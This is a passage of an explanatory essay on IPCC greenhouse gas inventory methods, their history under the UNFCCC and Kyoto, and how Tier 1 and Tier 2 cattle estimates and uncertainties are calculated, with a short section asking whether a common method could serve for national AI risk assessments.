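# Mandatory common methods in national reports: the IPCC inventory guidelines and the case for an AI risk assessment method

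## Prescribing how countries measure without prescribing what they must achieve

The Paris Agreement is a climate treaty that governments adopted in 2015 under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its parties aim to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels. Each party decides what to contribute, but has much less freedom in how it measures its emissions. It must report its greenhouse gas emissions and estimate them with methods that an international scientific body has written and the parties have agreed.

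That scientific body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are the countries that belong to the World Meteorological Organization or the UN Environment Programme. It is best known for its assessments of climate science, but it also publishes methodology reports, which are practical guidelines for compiling emission accounts. Countries agree on the methods in the CMA, the meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement, which adopts the treaty's detailed rules.

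Governments that cannot agree on what each must do can sometimes still agree on how each should measure. This approach may also apply outside climate policy, and governments might try it in fields such as artificial intelligence (AI).

### Target, content and method

A treaty on a shared problem can prescribe a target, the content of a report, or the method behind the report's numbers, and it can prescribe any one of these without the others. The target is the result a country must reach, such as cutting emissions 10% by 2030. The content is what a country must report to the others, such as its emissions by gas and by sector. The method is the procedure that produces the numbers, including which activities to count, which multipliers to apply, and what to do where data are missing.

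Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each country must put forward a "nationally determined contribution" every five years. Each contribution must go further than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition, but the country itself judges what that is and even picks the kind of target. The parties' rules, in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), mention absolute cuts across the whole economy, cuts in emission intensity (emissions per unit of output, for instance), cuts below a projected baseline (under which emissions can still rise if the projection is steep enough), and the climate side benefits of plans that serve some other purpose.

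Countries have less freedom over what they report. Each party must report its emissions and provide enough information for others to follow its progress, although the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Countries have the least freedom over method. They must use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines or explain a national method that is consistent with them. A method that countries agree on internationally, and that each must then use or justify departing from, is a *reference method*.

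### What an inventory is

The account itself is a *national inventory*: a country's yearly estimate of the greenhouse gases that human activity on its territory has put into the atmosphere, and of those that its forests and soils have taken out. "Estimate" is the right word. No country has a meter on every boiler, exhaust pipe and cow. As the IPCC (2008) explains in a primer on the guidelines, the commonest simple approach is a multiplication:

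emissions = activity data × emission factor

*Activity data* give the amount of some human activity; the IPCC's *Glossary* (2019) offers energy use, metal production and land areas as examples. The *emission factor* is the emission per unit of that activity. A country that burns 1.6 million tonnes of coal, at 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, reports 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. (Landfills and refrigerators, which release their gases over years, need more elaborate equations.)

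Governments often have the activity data already, because they keep energy and farm statistics for other reasons. Emission factors are harder to obtain because they have to be measured. A country without its own measurements can use a *default value* from the guidelines. Tier 1, the simplest level of method, uses default values, while higher tiers require national data or detailed models.

The gases also need a common unit, because a tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide. The conversion factor is *GWP-100*, the global warming potential over 100 years. It is the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a century as one tonne of the other gas. Multiplying a gas's mass by its GWP-100 gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

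Scientists revise these factors as they learn more. The Offset Guide (2019) lists methane at 21 in the IPCC's 1996 assessment, 23 in 2001, 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. Nitrous oxide, much of which comes from fertilised soil, fell from 310 to 265 over the same assessments. If every country had always used the newest figures, the methane in a dairy country's inventory would have grown by a third on paper even if its herd had not grown.

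So governments agree on one set of values and keep it for a while. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* says the Kyoto Protocol, the emissions treaty that preceded Paris, locked in the 1996 figures because changing them midway would be like moving the net once the ball is on its way to the goal. Developed countries moved to the 2007 figures for their inventories from 2015, according to the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*. Under the UNFCCC's *Common metrics decision*, all parties had to be using the 2013 figures by the end of 2024. The IPCC published newer figures in 2021, but inventories still count methane as 28 because the parties agreed to use the 2013 value.

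### Two countries with the same emissions

Suppose two countries, A and B, burn the same amount and type of coal and keep the same number of cattle, of the same breeds and on the same feed. Their true emissions are equal, but their statisticians use different methods to estimate them.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Coal burned | 1.6 million tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide from coal (2.5 tonnes per tonne) | 4.00 million tonnes | 4.00 million tonnes |
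| Cattle | 2 million | 2 million |
| Methane per animal per year | 70 kg (default value) | 50 kg (own measurements) |
| Methane from cattle | 140,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| GWP-100 of methane | 28 | 21 |
| Methane as carbon dioxide equivalent | 3.92 million tonnes | 2.10 million tonnes |
| **Reported total** | **7.92 million tonnes** | **6.10 million tonnes** |

B looks 23% cleaner than A, but the gap of 1.82 million tonnes comes entirely from how the emissions were calculated. The different emission factors account for 1.12 million tonnes, and the different GWP-100 values account for the other 0.70 million.

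Now suppose that A has pledged to cut its emissions by 10% over ten years. It burns 1.5 million tonnes of coal in the final year, down from 1.6 million in the base year, which cuts its emissions by 0.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its herd stays the same. A's scientists finish measuring the cattle and arrive at B's figure of 50 kg, which the inventory team adopts for the final year. That year's total is 3.75 + 2.80 = 6.55 million tonnes, against 7.92 million in the base year. A's emissions appear to have fallen by 17%, well over the 10% it pledged.

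With the old emission factor in both years, the total would have fallen 3.2%, from 7.92 to 7.67 million tonnes. With the new factor in both, it would have fallen 3.7%, from 6.80 to 6.55 million tonnes. Country A falls far short of its target either way, and reaches it only by using the old factor for the first year and the new one for the second.

An emissions trend can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. *Time Series Consistency* (Witi, Romano and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the IPCC's update to its guidelines, lists ordinary reasons for changing a method, among them better data, more staff and the discovery that the old method did not follow the guidelines. It counts such changes as an essential part of improving an inventory. The problem arises when a country changes its method without recalculating the early years. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Time Series Consistency*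 (2006), a summary of the earlier version of the chapter, notes that a trend mixing methods reflects refinements to the methods as well as changes in emissions.

The remedy is *recalculation*. When A adopts the new factor, it also recalculates the base year with that factor, which removes the part of the cut that came only from the change of factor. But the compilers must know why the factor changed. If A's farmers had switched to a new feed in year six and the animals emitted less afterwards, the lower factor would apply only from year six onwards, and using it for the base year would erase a real reduction.

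### What a common method gives

Common rules make countries easier to compare, though they would not fully close the gap between A and B. The parties' agreement on a single GWP-100 removes 0.70 million tonnes of it. But the IPCC guidelines allow one country to use a default emission factor and its neighbour to use one based on measurements, so A could still report 7.92 million tonnes and B 6.80, both correctly. Under the guidelines, each country must document its choice, so that an outsider can see where the remaining difference comes from, and should use better methods for its largest sources if it has the resources. A reference method in this sense is a shared set of rules for choosing methods and explaining the choice, rather than a single formula for everyone.

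Recalculating earlier years with the current method gives a country a consistent trend. Such trends may matter more than comparisons between countries, since most pledges are defined relative to a country's own past or projected emissions. A default value that is 20% too high every year distorts the trend little if the source keeps roughly the same share of the total.

Common methods also make it possible to add up national totals. Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to National GHG Inventories*, note that shared concepts help to prevent double counting and omissions. Suppose a lorry fills its tank in country A and drives across country B. If A counts fuel sold and B counts kilometres driven, both inventories include the emissions from driving in B; if the countries swap methods, neither does. The IPCC rule assigns the emissions to the country that sold the fuel,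 mainly because sales statistics are easy to get and usually more accurate. Countries report fuel for international ships and aircraft separately from their national totals, so it has to be added back to get a world total. Parties to the Paris Agreement need such sums to take stock of their collective progress every five years. Goodwin and Kizzier (2018), in *Elaborating the Paris Agreement*, observe that reliable inventories matter both for this and for judging each country against its own pledge.

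### What it cannot give

The IPCC inventory methods do not specify how much a country must cut its emissions. The November 2026 climate summit in Antalya ended without an overarching agreement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments could not agree on whether to reaffirm an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels, and the draft they failed to adopt acknowledged that temperatures would probably overshoot the treaty's 1.5 °C goal. Countries must still file inventories, because that duty comes from the treaty and the 2018 rules. They can therefore keep reporting emissions carefully and comparably while those emissions remain far too high.

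A common method also does not guarantee correct numbers. If the guidelines' default value for cattle emissions is wrong everywhere, the countries that rely on it will report comparable estimates that are all wrong.

Method and target are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. A few months before the parties adopted the rules, Goodwin and Kizzier warned that moving from the IPCC's 1996 guidelines to those of 2006 would change many countries' totals, often upwards, and that this could cause trouble for a government that had based its pledge on the old figures. A change of method can make the same pledge harder or easier to keep, so governments have a reason to care about technical guidelines.

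### The question for AI

A *risk assessment* is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, with the uncertainty stated. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do, for example whether it can complete a software task or carry out a simulated attack on a computer network. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Suppose that 10 of 50 students can complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and the internet, and 20 of another 50 can do it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a doubling, and a government makes a choice of method when it decides which to report.

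Countries might agree to assess AI risks by a common method while each keeps its own AI policy, much as they share emissions inventory rules and set their own climate targets. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is one body that could conceivably write such a method. The parallel is imperfect because a risk estimate is a judgement about the future, whereas an inventory estimates emissions that have already happened. A true figure for those emissions exists even if nobody knows it exactly, and better data can bring the estimate closer to it.

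The difference shows up when someone tries to check the number. Suppose one government puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack at 5% and another, in the same circumstances, puts it at 0.5%. A year without an attack has a probability of 95% on the higher estimate and 99.5% on the lower, so it is almost no evidence of which government was right. Twenty years without one would have a probability of about 36% on the higher estimate and 90% on the lower. That would be some evidence for the lower estimate, but the AI systems assessed would have been replaced long before then.

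National estimates of AI risk would also be hard to add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and the fuel-sales rule assigns the emissions from each litre to the country where it was sold. It is less obvious which country should count the risk from an AI model that a company in one country builds and people in forty others use. All forty-one might count it, or each might leave it to another.

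The contrast is only partial, because inventories also involve a good deal of judgement, both in their default values and in the choice of a 100-year time horizon for global warming potential (GWP-100). A capability evaluation by itself records whether a system completed a task under particular conditions. Judgement enters when assessors use that result to estimate harm in the world. It is an open question how much of that estimation governments could agree to do by the same steps, and whether their estimates would then be comparable enough to be useful.

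## From comparable methods in the Climate Convention to enforcement under Kyoto, 1992–2005

### Methane from Indian rice fields

In the early 1990s the US government estimated that India's flooded rice fields emitted 38 million tonnes of methane a year. Indian scientists under A.P. Mitra monitored the fields and estimated about 4 million. Zee News' *When Indian scientist disproved US data on methane emission* reports both numbers, citing Jairam Ramesh, who was India's environment minister when the article appeared. At the GWP-100 of 21 from the IPCC's 1996 assessment, the difference of 34 million tonnes equals 714 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was roughly what India was then emitting from fossil fuels, so its government had good reason to care which estimate other countries believed as it entered climate negotiations.

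Ramesh was not neutral, so how each side got its number matters more than his account. The American estimate applied emission rates measured in other countries to India's rice area. This method suits rice poorly because emissions vary with growing conditions. Bacteria in waterlogged soil, where there is no oxygen, turn plant matter into methane, but other bacteria consume much of it before it reaches the air. A background paper for the IPCC inventory programme puts the share consumed at more than half early in the season and up to 90% late in it. When farmers drain a field for a few days, oxygen enters the soil and methane production falls. The same paper notes that farmers grow rice in nearly 90 countries, with very different soils, climates and water supplies.

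The early estimate of around 3 million tonnes that India's own scientists had taken to IPCC meetings was no better founded, because it rested on limited data (Parashar, 1994, *Methane Budget from Paddy Fields in India*). In 1991, India's National Physical Laboratory and several other institutes and universities therefore began a national measurement campaign.

Gupta, Sharma and colleagues (2002) later drew on a decade of such measurements in *Scientific basis for establishing country greenhouse gas estimates for rice-based agriculture*. Fields flooded all season emitted 15.3 grams of methane per square metre, fields drained once emitted 6.9 grams, and fields drained several times emitted 2.2 grams. India grew rice on roughly 42 million hectares at the time, so a total of 38 million tonnes would require an average of about 90 grams per square metre, some six times the average for continuously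 flooded fields.

Most of the campaign's data came from soils low in carbon, according to India Environment Portal's *High carbon in paddy fields questions India's methane emission levels*, and carbon-rich soils give methane-producing bacteria more to feed on. A University of Calcutta team that measured fields south of Kolkata in 2003–04 recorded a peak of 16.5 milligrams per square metre per hour, far above earlier readings from low-carbon fields. Prabhat Gupta, who had compiled the campaign's database, accepted the finding and agreed that data on soil type were scarce. So 4 million tonnes may well be too low. But even a field that emitted at the Kolkata peak rate day and night for a hundred days would release about 40 grams per square metre, less than half of what the American figure implies.

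The Indian crop scientist S.K. Sinha also disputed the IPCC's 1990 estimate that the world's rice fields emit 110 million tonnes of methane a year. In Down To Earth's *A lot of gas*, Sinha starts from the world harvest of 527 million tonnes of rice, which implies about 1,300 million tonnes of plant matter. The roots of that crop would release some 130 million tonnes of sugars, and bacteria that convert about a tenth of this into methane would make 13 million tonnes at most. His argument is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but 13 million tonnes is doubtful as an upper limit because it counts only what living roots release, and farmers also plough straw and manure into their fields.

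### Who gets the credit for the sinks

Another dispute of those years was over how to calculate each country's responsibility for global warming, which fieldwork could not settle. The 1990–91 edition of *World Resources*, from the World Resources Institute in Washington, concluded that developing countries caused nearly half of global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). According to Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, they objected to how the institute treated natural sinks, the oceans, forests and soils that absorb part of what people emit. The institute had credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest emitters received the largest credits.

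The rule for dividing sinks among countries can greatly change how much blame each country bears. Suppose the world emits 100 units and the sinks absorb 50. A rich country with a fifth of the people emits 80 units, and a poor country with the rest emits 20. If the sinks are divided in proportion to emissions, the rich country has net emissions of 40 and the poor country 10, so the poor country bears a fifth of the blame. If they are divided by population, the rich country gets a credit of 10 and has net emissions of 70. The poor country gets a credit of 40, which exceeds its emissions, so it bears no blame.

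Agarwal and Narain preferred to divide natural sinks by population. A critic whose reply appears on India Environment Portal saw some justice in their politics but called population an unrelated basis for the division, and accused them of manipulating data in their turn. A United Nations University book acknowledges some appeal in sharing out the sinks but points out that some of them grow as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rises, so the quantity to be shared depends on how much everyone has already emitted.

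Scientists could narrow the rice dispute by measuring more fields. The dispute over sinks was about what each person is entitled to, so the only way to get a common answer was for governments to agree on one. National inventories avoid most of the sinks dispute because a country reports its emissions and the removals by its own land, and no country gets credit for the open ocean.

### What the Convention asks for

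Governments adopted the UNFCCC in New York on 9 May 1992. Article 4.1(a) obliges every party to compile, update and publish a national inventory of its emissions and removals, using "comparable methodologies". The Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of all member governments, is to agree on these methods and, under Article 7.2(d), to promote and refine them. Under Article 12, each party must send its inventory to the COP, as far as its capacities permit. Developed countries had to make their first report within six months of joining. Developing countries had three years, and the least developed could choose their own time.

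None of the three articles specifies who should write the methods or sets a penalty for ignoring them. The IPCC wrote the methods with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, and the International Energy Agency, which already collected fuel statistics. The IPCC published the first guidelines in 1995.

A 1996 revision of the guidelines reworked the method for nitrous oxide from farmland and added methods for industrial gases such as sulphur hexafluoride. Countries were asked to report their rice area under each water regime, and the method applied lower emission rates to drained fields. The extrapolated figure for India had failed because it did not make this distinction.

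The 1996 guidelines left many decisions to the compiler, including how much effort to spend on each source. The IPCC therefore accepted a further volume, the good practice guidance, in Montreal in May 2000. It introduced the *key category* (then "key source category"), a source whose emissions are large enough, in level or trend, that a country should use a better method to estimate them. It also set out how to estimate uncertainty, check data and recalculate earlier years. A companion volume of 2003 did the same for forests and other land. The 2006 guidelines retain the calculation methods in a much more developed form.

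### Kyoto's targets and Article 5

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 placed greater demands on the inventories. Its text, which opens the UNFCCC's *Greenhouse gas inventories and additional information submitted by Parties*, committed developed countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Each country's target was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Its allowance for the five years, called its "assigned amount", was that percentage of base-year emissions multiplied by five. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of 92% could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the period. Countries could also buy and sell units of one tonne each.

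This gave the base-year inventory a financial value. If the same country overstated its 1990 emissions by 1 million tonnes, it gained 4.6 million units that it could use or sell. Understating emissions in 2008–2012 had a similar effect, and Article 5 of the Protocol was meant to prevent both.

Article 5.1 of the Kyoto Protocol required each country with a target to have a *national system* for estimating emissions by the start of 2007, a year before the commitment period began. The parties set out the duties in a decision adopted in Montreal in November 2005. A government had to name a single body responsible for the inventory, give it enough competent staff to work on time, estimate the uncertainty of every source, and archive the data and factors behind each number so that foreign reviewers could inspect them.

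Article 5.2 required methods "accepted by" the IPCC and agreed upon by the COP at its third session, held in Kyoto in 1997. In practice these were the 1996 guidelines. Scientists' acceptance was therefore not enough, because governments also had to agree. The parties could revise the methods later, but a revision would apply only to targets adopted after it. Article 5.3 set the same rules for global warming potentials.

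The freeze on methods left it unclear how to treat guidance that the IPCC produced after 1997. The parties endorsed the guidance of 2000 as an "elaboration" of the 1996 guidelines, then made it compulsory for countries with targets. They probably chose the word "elaboration" with care, since a "revision" would have had to wait for the next set of targets.

### The conservative adjustment

Article 5.2 called for "appropriate adjustments" where a country did not use the agreed methods. A UNFCCC document shows that the parties had a draft of the technical rules by December 2003, but they could adopt them only after the Protocol entered into force in 2005.

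Each year a team of experts, nominated mainly by governments and coordinated by the UNFCCC secretariat, reviewed each country's inventory. If the team found a gap, a departure from the IPCC methods or a number too poorly documented to check, it first gave the country a chance to correct the fault. If the country failed to do so, the team calculated a replacement for the faulty part only. For example, if the emission factor was wrong but the activity data were sound, the team changed only the factor.

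The review team chose a replacement estimate by trying methods in a fixed order. It began with the IPCC's simplest method and default values. If that was impossible, it extended the country's own earlier figures, either directly or using a related statistic such as population. Failing that, it could estimate the missing emissions from another gas or source in the same inventory, and as a last resort it could use an average rate from similar countries. Under the rules, reviewers were not to spend time looking for national data that the government had not supplied.

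The team then multiplied the result by a *conservativeness factor*, which shifted the estimate to the country's disadvantage. Emissions in 2008–2012 could be overestimated but not underestimated, and base-year emissions could be underestimated but not overestimated.

Suppose a country reports 100,000 tonnes of methane from landfills in both the base year and 2008, using a factor it cannot document. The default method gives 120,000 tonnes for each year. With an illustrative margin of 10%, the 2008 figure becomes 132,000 tonnes. The base-year figure would become 108,000, but raising it would enlarge the country's allowance, so the rules forbid the adjustment and the figure stays at 100,000. The landfills' recorded emissions for 2008 are then 32% higher than in the base year, though nothing about the landfills has changed. At a GWP-100 of 21, the country needs another 672,000 units for 2008.

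The parties described the adjustment as an incentive to report properly and did not accept it as a substitute. A country that disputed an adjustment could take it to the Protocol's Compliance Committee. It could also later replace an adjusted figure for 2008–2012 with a better estimate of its own, if reviewers accepted the estimate, but an adjustment to the base year became permanent once the allowance was fixed.

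### When a bad inventory became a breach

Small adjustments only cost units, whereas large or repeated ones could shut a country out of the carbon market. The rules in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) made a working national system and a yearly inventory conditions for trading in emission units. They also set numerical limits:

- A country failed if it left out a source that accounted for 7% or more of its emissions.
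- It failed if adjustments raised its total by more than 7% in a single year, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the period.
- It failed if reviewers had to adjust the same key source, of 2% of emissions or more, three years running, unless it had asked for help beforehand and was receiving it.

An inventory more than six weeks late also counted as a failure, according to a UNFCCC (2012) edition of the same decision. Because of the running total, countries that were wrong by a moderate amount every year could fail too. A country whose total needed a 6% correction each year would pass the annual test but exceed the limit of 20 in the fourth year.

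### Greece and Canada, 2008

Greece was the first country to lose its right to trade. Its environment ministry had outsourced the inventory to the National Observatory of Athens. According to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*, the contract expired in early 2007 and the ministry did nothing to keep the work going. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) also records that responsibility for the inventory was being transferred when the reviewers arrived. They could not meet the incoming staff or establish how the old team had passed on its knowledge. The inventory due on 15 April 2007 reached the UN on 23 November.

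The Committee's enforcement branch heard Greece's case in March 2008 and on 17 April confirmed its finding that Greece had breached the rules on national systems. Greece had to submit a plan within three months and admit reviewers to the country, and it could not use the Protocol's trading mechanisms until it had resolved the problem. Greece argued its case again that April, and the branch replied that delivering one inventory on time did not prove that the system worked. The finding concerned the office that produced Greece's emission figures, not whether the figures were correct. The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading* called the punishment unprecedented.

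Greece's suspension from emissions trading lasted just under seven months. The enforcement branch sent back Greece's first plan in October. Reviewers who had visited Athens then reported that the new system was fully operational, with ministry staff involved throughout the new contractor's five-year term and stand-ins to cover departures. The UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) restored Greece's right to trade on 13 November and noted that the latest inventory was considerably better than earlier ones. The sanction got the ministry to staff its inventory office, though it probably did little financial damage, since Greece still had more than four years of the commitment period in which to trade.

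Canada's case began in April 2008, the month of the final ruling against Greece. It concerned Canada's national registry, the electronic ledger in which a country records its units. The branch dropped the case in June 2008, after Canada had set up a registry. In 2011, with emissions far above its target, Canada announced it was leaving the Protocol. The compliance rules could punish a country for a careless inventory, but they had little power over a government willing to leave.

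Kyoto's inventory rules did not apply to most of the world. Thirty-nine countries had reported under them by late 2008. India had not, because developing countries had no targets. For all other countries, Article 10(a) of the Protocol called only for programmes, "where relevant and to the extent possible", to improve local emission factors and activity data, as India's rice campaign had done. Kyoto could penalise a faulty inventory because the inventory determined how many units a country had to hold, and governments wanted access to the market in those units. The Paris Agreement later extended the IPCC's methods to nearly every country, with much weaker consequences for applying them incorrectly.

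## How the 2006 IPCC Guidelines turn national data into an estimate

By the time Greece lost its trading rights in 2008, the IPCC had published a successor to the 1996 guidelines used under Kyoto. It wrote them at the UNFCCC's invitation, according to the IPCC's *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (2006). The first of the five volumes covers problems common to all sources, such as uncertainty and changes of method. The others cover energy, industry, land use (including farming) and waste.

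Most chapters on individual sources start by multiplying activity data by an emission factor, and offer up to three tiers of method for finding the factor. Cattle are a useful example to follow through the whole procedure because they emit a large share of many countries' methane.

### Five million cattle with default values

Microbes in the rumen, the large first chamber of a cow's stomach, ferment grass and other feed that the cow could not digest by itself. This *enteric fermentation* produces methane, most of which the cow belches out. Cows that are bigger or give more milk eat more and generally emit more methane.

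*Emissions from Livestock and Manure Management* (Dong, Mangino and colleagues, 2006) divides the calculation into three steps. The compiler splits the herd into groups, finds an emission factor for each group, then multiplies each factor by the number of animals in that group and adds up the results.

The number of animals has to be an annual average. A farm that raises 600,000 broiler chickens a year and slaughters each at 60 days has only about 99,000 birds at any one time (600,000 × 60 ÷ 365). Counting all 600,000 would multiply its estimated emissions by about six. Dairy cows live for years, so a single census may be enough for them.

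Under Tier 1, the compiler takes the emission factor from a table of regional defaults. The default for a dairy cow is 128 kg of methane a year in North America, where the average cow gives 8,400 kg of milk, and 46 kg in Africa and the Middle East, where the average cow gives 475 kg. Defaults for other cattle range from 27 kg on the Indian subcontinent to 60 kg in Oceania. These figures are calculated from typical weights, diets and milk yields. The IPCC (2009) replaced the whole cattle table because the original used some parameters from its older guidance.

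Suppose a Latin American country has 1 million dairy cows and 4 million other cattle. The defaults for the region are 72 kg of methane a year for a dairy cow and 56 kg for other cattle. The dairy cows therefore emit 72,000 tonnes and the other cattle 224,000 tonnes, for a total of 296,000 tonnes. Multiplying by methane's GWP-100 of 28 gives 8.29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The two headcounts are the only national data in the calculation.

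### The same herd with national data

For a Tier 2 estimate the country has to find out what its cattle eat. Government vets weigh a sample of animals, farmers report milk yields, and a laboratory measures how digestible the feed is. From these the compiler calculates how much energy an animal needs to stay alive, walk, grow, produce milk, carry a calf and pull a plough, and then how much feed would supply it. The result is the animal's gross energy intake in megajoules (MJ) a day. A second number, the methane conversion factor, gives the percentage of that energy that leaves the animal as methane. The emission factor is then

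emission factor = daily energy intake × (conversion factor ÷ 100) × 365 ÷ 55.65

where 55.65 is the energy in a kilogram of methane, in MJ.

Suppose each of the country's dairy cows takes in 200 MJ of feed energy a day. At the guidelines' conversion factor of 6.5%, 13 MJ of that becomes methane. Over a year that is 4,745 MJ, or 85 kg of methane. Each of the other cattle takes in 110 MJ a day and emits 47 kg a year.

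| | Tier 1 (regional defaults) | Tier 2 (national data) |
|---|---|---|
| Methane per dairy cow per year | 72 kg | 85 kg |
| Methane per head of other cattle per year | 56 kg | 47 kg |
| Methane from 1 million dairy cows | 72,000 tonnes | 85,000 tonnes |
| Methane from 4 million other cattle | 224,000 tonnes | 188,000 tonnes |
| Total methane | 296,000 tonnes | 273,000 tonnes |
| **Carbon dioxide equivalent (× 28)** | **8.29 million tonnes** | **7.64 million tonnes** |

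The total falls by about 8%, but the two factors change by much more than that, in opposite directions. Solving the equation for intake gives about 169 MJ a day for the default dairy cow, which is consistent with an animal producing 800 kg of milk a year. This country's cows are evidently more productive. Its other cattle are probably smaller than the regional average, or include more calves.

Dong and colleagues also give a way to check the intake figures. A kilogram of dry feed contains about 18.45 MJ, and cattle normally eat 2–3% of their body weight in dry feed each day. A daily intake of 200 MJ is 10.8 kg of feed, or 2.7% of the weight of a 400 kg cow, which is plausible. If the result were 6%, the compiler would have to look for a mistake.

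A Tier 2 estimate can still depend on a default value from the guidelines. The 6.5% conversion factor used here is one such value, with a range of one percentage point either way. Cattle fattened on grain convert only about 3% of their feed energy to methane. Researchers measure the conversion factor by keeping an animal in a sealed chamber, or by using a tracer gas that lets it graze normally. Few had measured it for animals on tropical pastures by 2006, and one study from 1999 found values outside the published range. A 10% error in feed digestibility also produces a 12–20% error in the methane estimate.

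Tier 3 covers more detailed methods, such as models of digestion that follow the chemistry of the diet or programmes of direct measurement. Dong and colleagues ask for international peer review of these methods and warn that a Tier 3 model with poor data can give worse results than Tier 2. They also say that a country should count feed additives and vaccines said to reduce methane only if published evidence shows that they work on real farms, and only for the animals whose owners demonstrably use them. Without these limits, a government could report lower emissions because of a product that doesn't work or that farmers don't use.

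### How far off the estimate could be

The IPCC expresses uncertainty as a percentage either side of the estimate, chosen so that the true value should lie inside the range 95% of the time. When a compiler multiplies two uncertain numbers, the percentages combine as follows:

uncertainty of the product = √(first uncertainty² + second uncertainty²)

Dong and colleagues say that a livestock count should be accurate to within 20%. They put the uncertainty of Tier 1 emission factors at 30–50% and that of Tier 2 factors at around 20%, provided that the country analyses its own case. Taking the cautious end for Tier 1, the country's cattle estimate has an uncertainty of √(20² + 50²) = 54%. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.8 to 12.8 million tonnes. Under Tier 2 the uncertainty is √(20² + 20²) = 28%, and the range narrows to between 5.5 and 9.8 million. (The GWP-100 adds nothing because its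 value is fixed by agreement.)

Because the formula squares the percentages, the larger one largely determines the result. With the default factors, a perfect cattle census would reduce the uncertainty only from 54% to 50%. With the Tier 2 factors, it would reduce the uncertainty from 28% to 20%, so a better census becomes worth paying for once the country knows more about its cows.

A similar rule applies when the compiler adds sources together, except that each percentage is first multiplied by the size of the source:

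uncertainty of the sum = √((first uncertainty × first source)² + (second uncertainty × second source)²) ÷ (first source + second source)

Suppose the country also emits 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel, known to within 5%. The combined uncertainty is then 16% with Tier 1 cattle factors and 9% with Tier 2. If the country measured its fuel emissions perfectly but kept Tier 1 for cattle, it would still be almost 16%, even though fuel accounts for more than two-thirds of the emissions.

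Both formulas assume that the errors are independent and not too large. When either assumption fails, the IPCC allows a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The IPCC guidance on uncertainty describes one that Ogle and colleagues (2003) ran for carbon in American farm soils. After 50,000 runs, they estimated that mineral soils gained 10.8 million tonnes of carbon a year, with a range of 6.5 to 15.3 million.

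Neither approach detects estimates that are consistently too high or too low. Compilers are supposed to remove known biases first, and the calculation then treats any remaining error as random. A 50% margin around the early American estimate of methane from India's rice fields would have run from 19 to 57 million tonnes, and even the low end is far above the Indian scientists' estimate of 4 million.

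Often nobody has the data to calculate an uncertainty, so the compiler asks an expert. The IPCC recommends a formal interview, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The interviewer might ask for a high value that the true figure has only a one in 40 chance of exceeding, ask what could cause such a value, and then do the same for the low end. If several experts disagree, the compiler should keep the full spread of their answers and not press them to agree.

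### Which sources deserve the effort

No country can afford to measure everything in detail, so each uses a key category analysis to decide where better methods will most improve its inventory. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater, 2019) describes two calculations for this analysis.

For the *level* assessment, the compiler divides each source or sink by the sum of all sources and sinks, ranks them from largest to smallest, and adds up the shares until they reach 95%. The categories that make up this 95% are the key categories. Sinks count as positive numbers, so a forest that absorbs 10 million tonnes ranks equally with a power sector that emits 10 million. In Finland's inventory for 2016, the largest category was the forest, which took up 35.8 million tonnes and made up 32% of the total on this measure. Coal and other solid fuels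 in the energy industries came next with 8%.

The *trend* assessment does the same with changes since the base year. It catches sources that are still small but growing fast, and ones that have shrunk. Here is a simplified inventory for the cattle country, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Source | Base year | Latest year | Share of level | Share of trend | Key category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
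| Fuel | 18.0 | 20.0 | 66.9% | 76.9% | Yes, level and trend |
| Cattle | 8.3 | 8.3 | 27.8% | 0% | Yes, level |
| Landfills | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 0% | Yes, level |
| Refrigerants | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.0% | 23.1% | Yes, trend |

Fuel and cattle together reach 94.7%, so landfills are needed to pass 95% and are also a key category. Refrigerants are not a key category by level, but they account for almost a quarter of the change. In a real inventory, the compiler would divide fuel into coal, diesel, petrol and so on, and many smaller sources would be on neither list.

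The zero trend for cattle may be wrong. The herd has not changed and the default factor is the same every year, so a Tier 1 estimate cannot show any change. If the cows have been giving more milk, their emissions have risen, but the table will not show it. Goodwin and colleagues partly address this problem by asking compilers to add categories by judgement, for example where they expect strong growth or where the country is using a new technique to cut emissions.

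A more demanding version of the analysis also weights each source by its uncertainty. Under the IPCC's 2000 guidance, the key categories in this version were those that made up 90% of the total uncertainty, according to a GHG Management Institute training course. The resulting list is usually shorter, and this country's cattle would probably be at the top of it.

The choice of tier then follows from a decision tree. For cattle, it works like this:

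1. If the country has its own Tier 3 method, it uses that.
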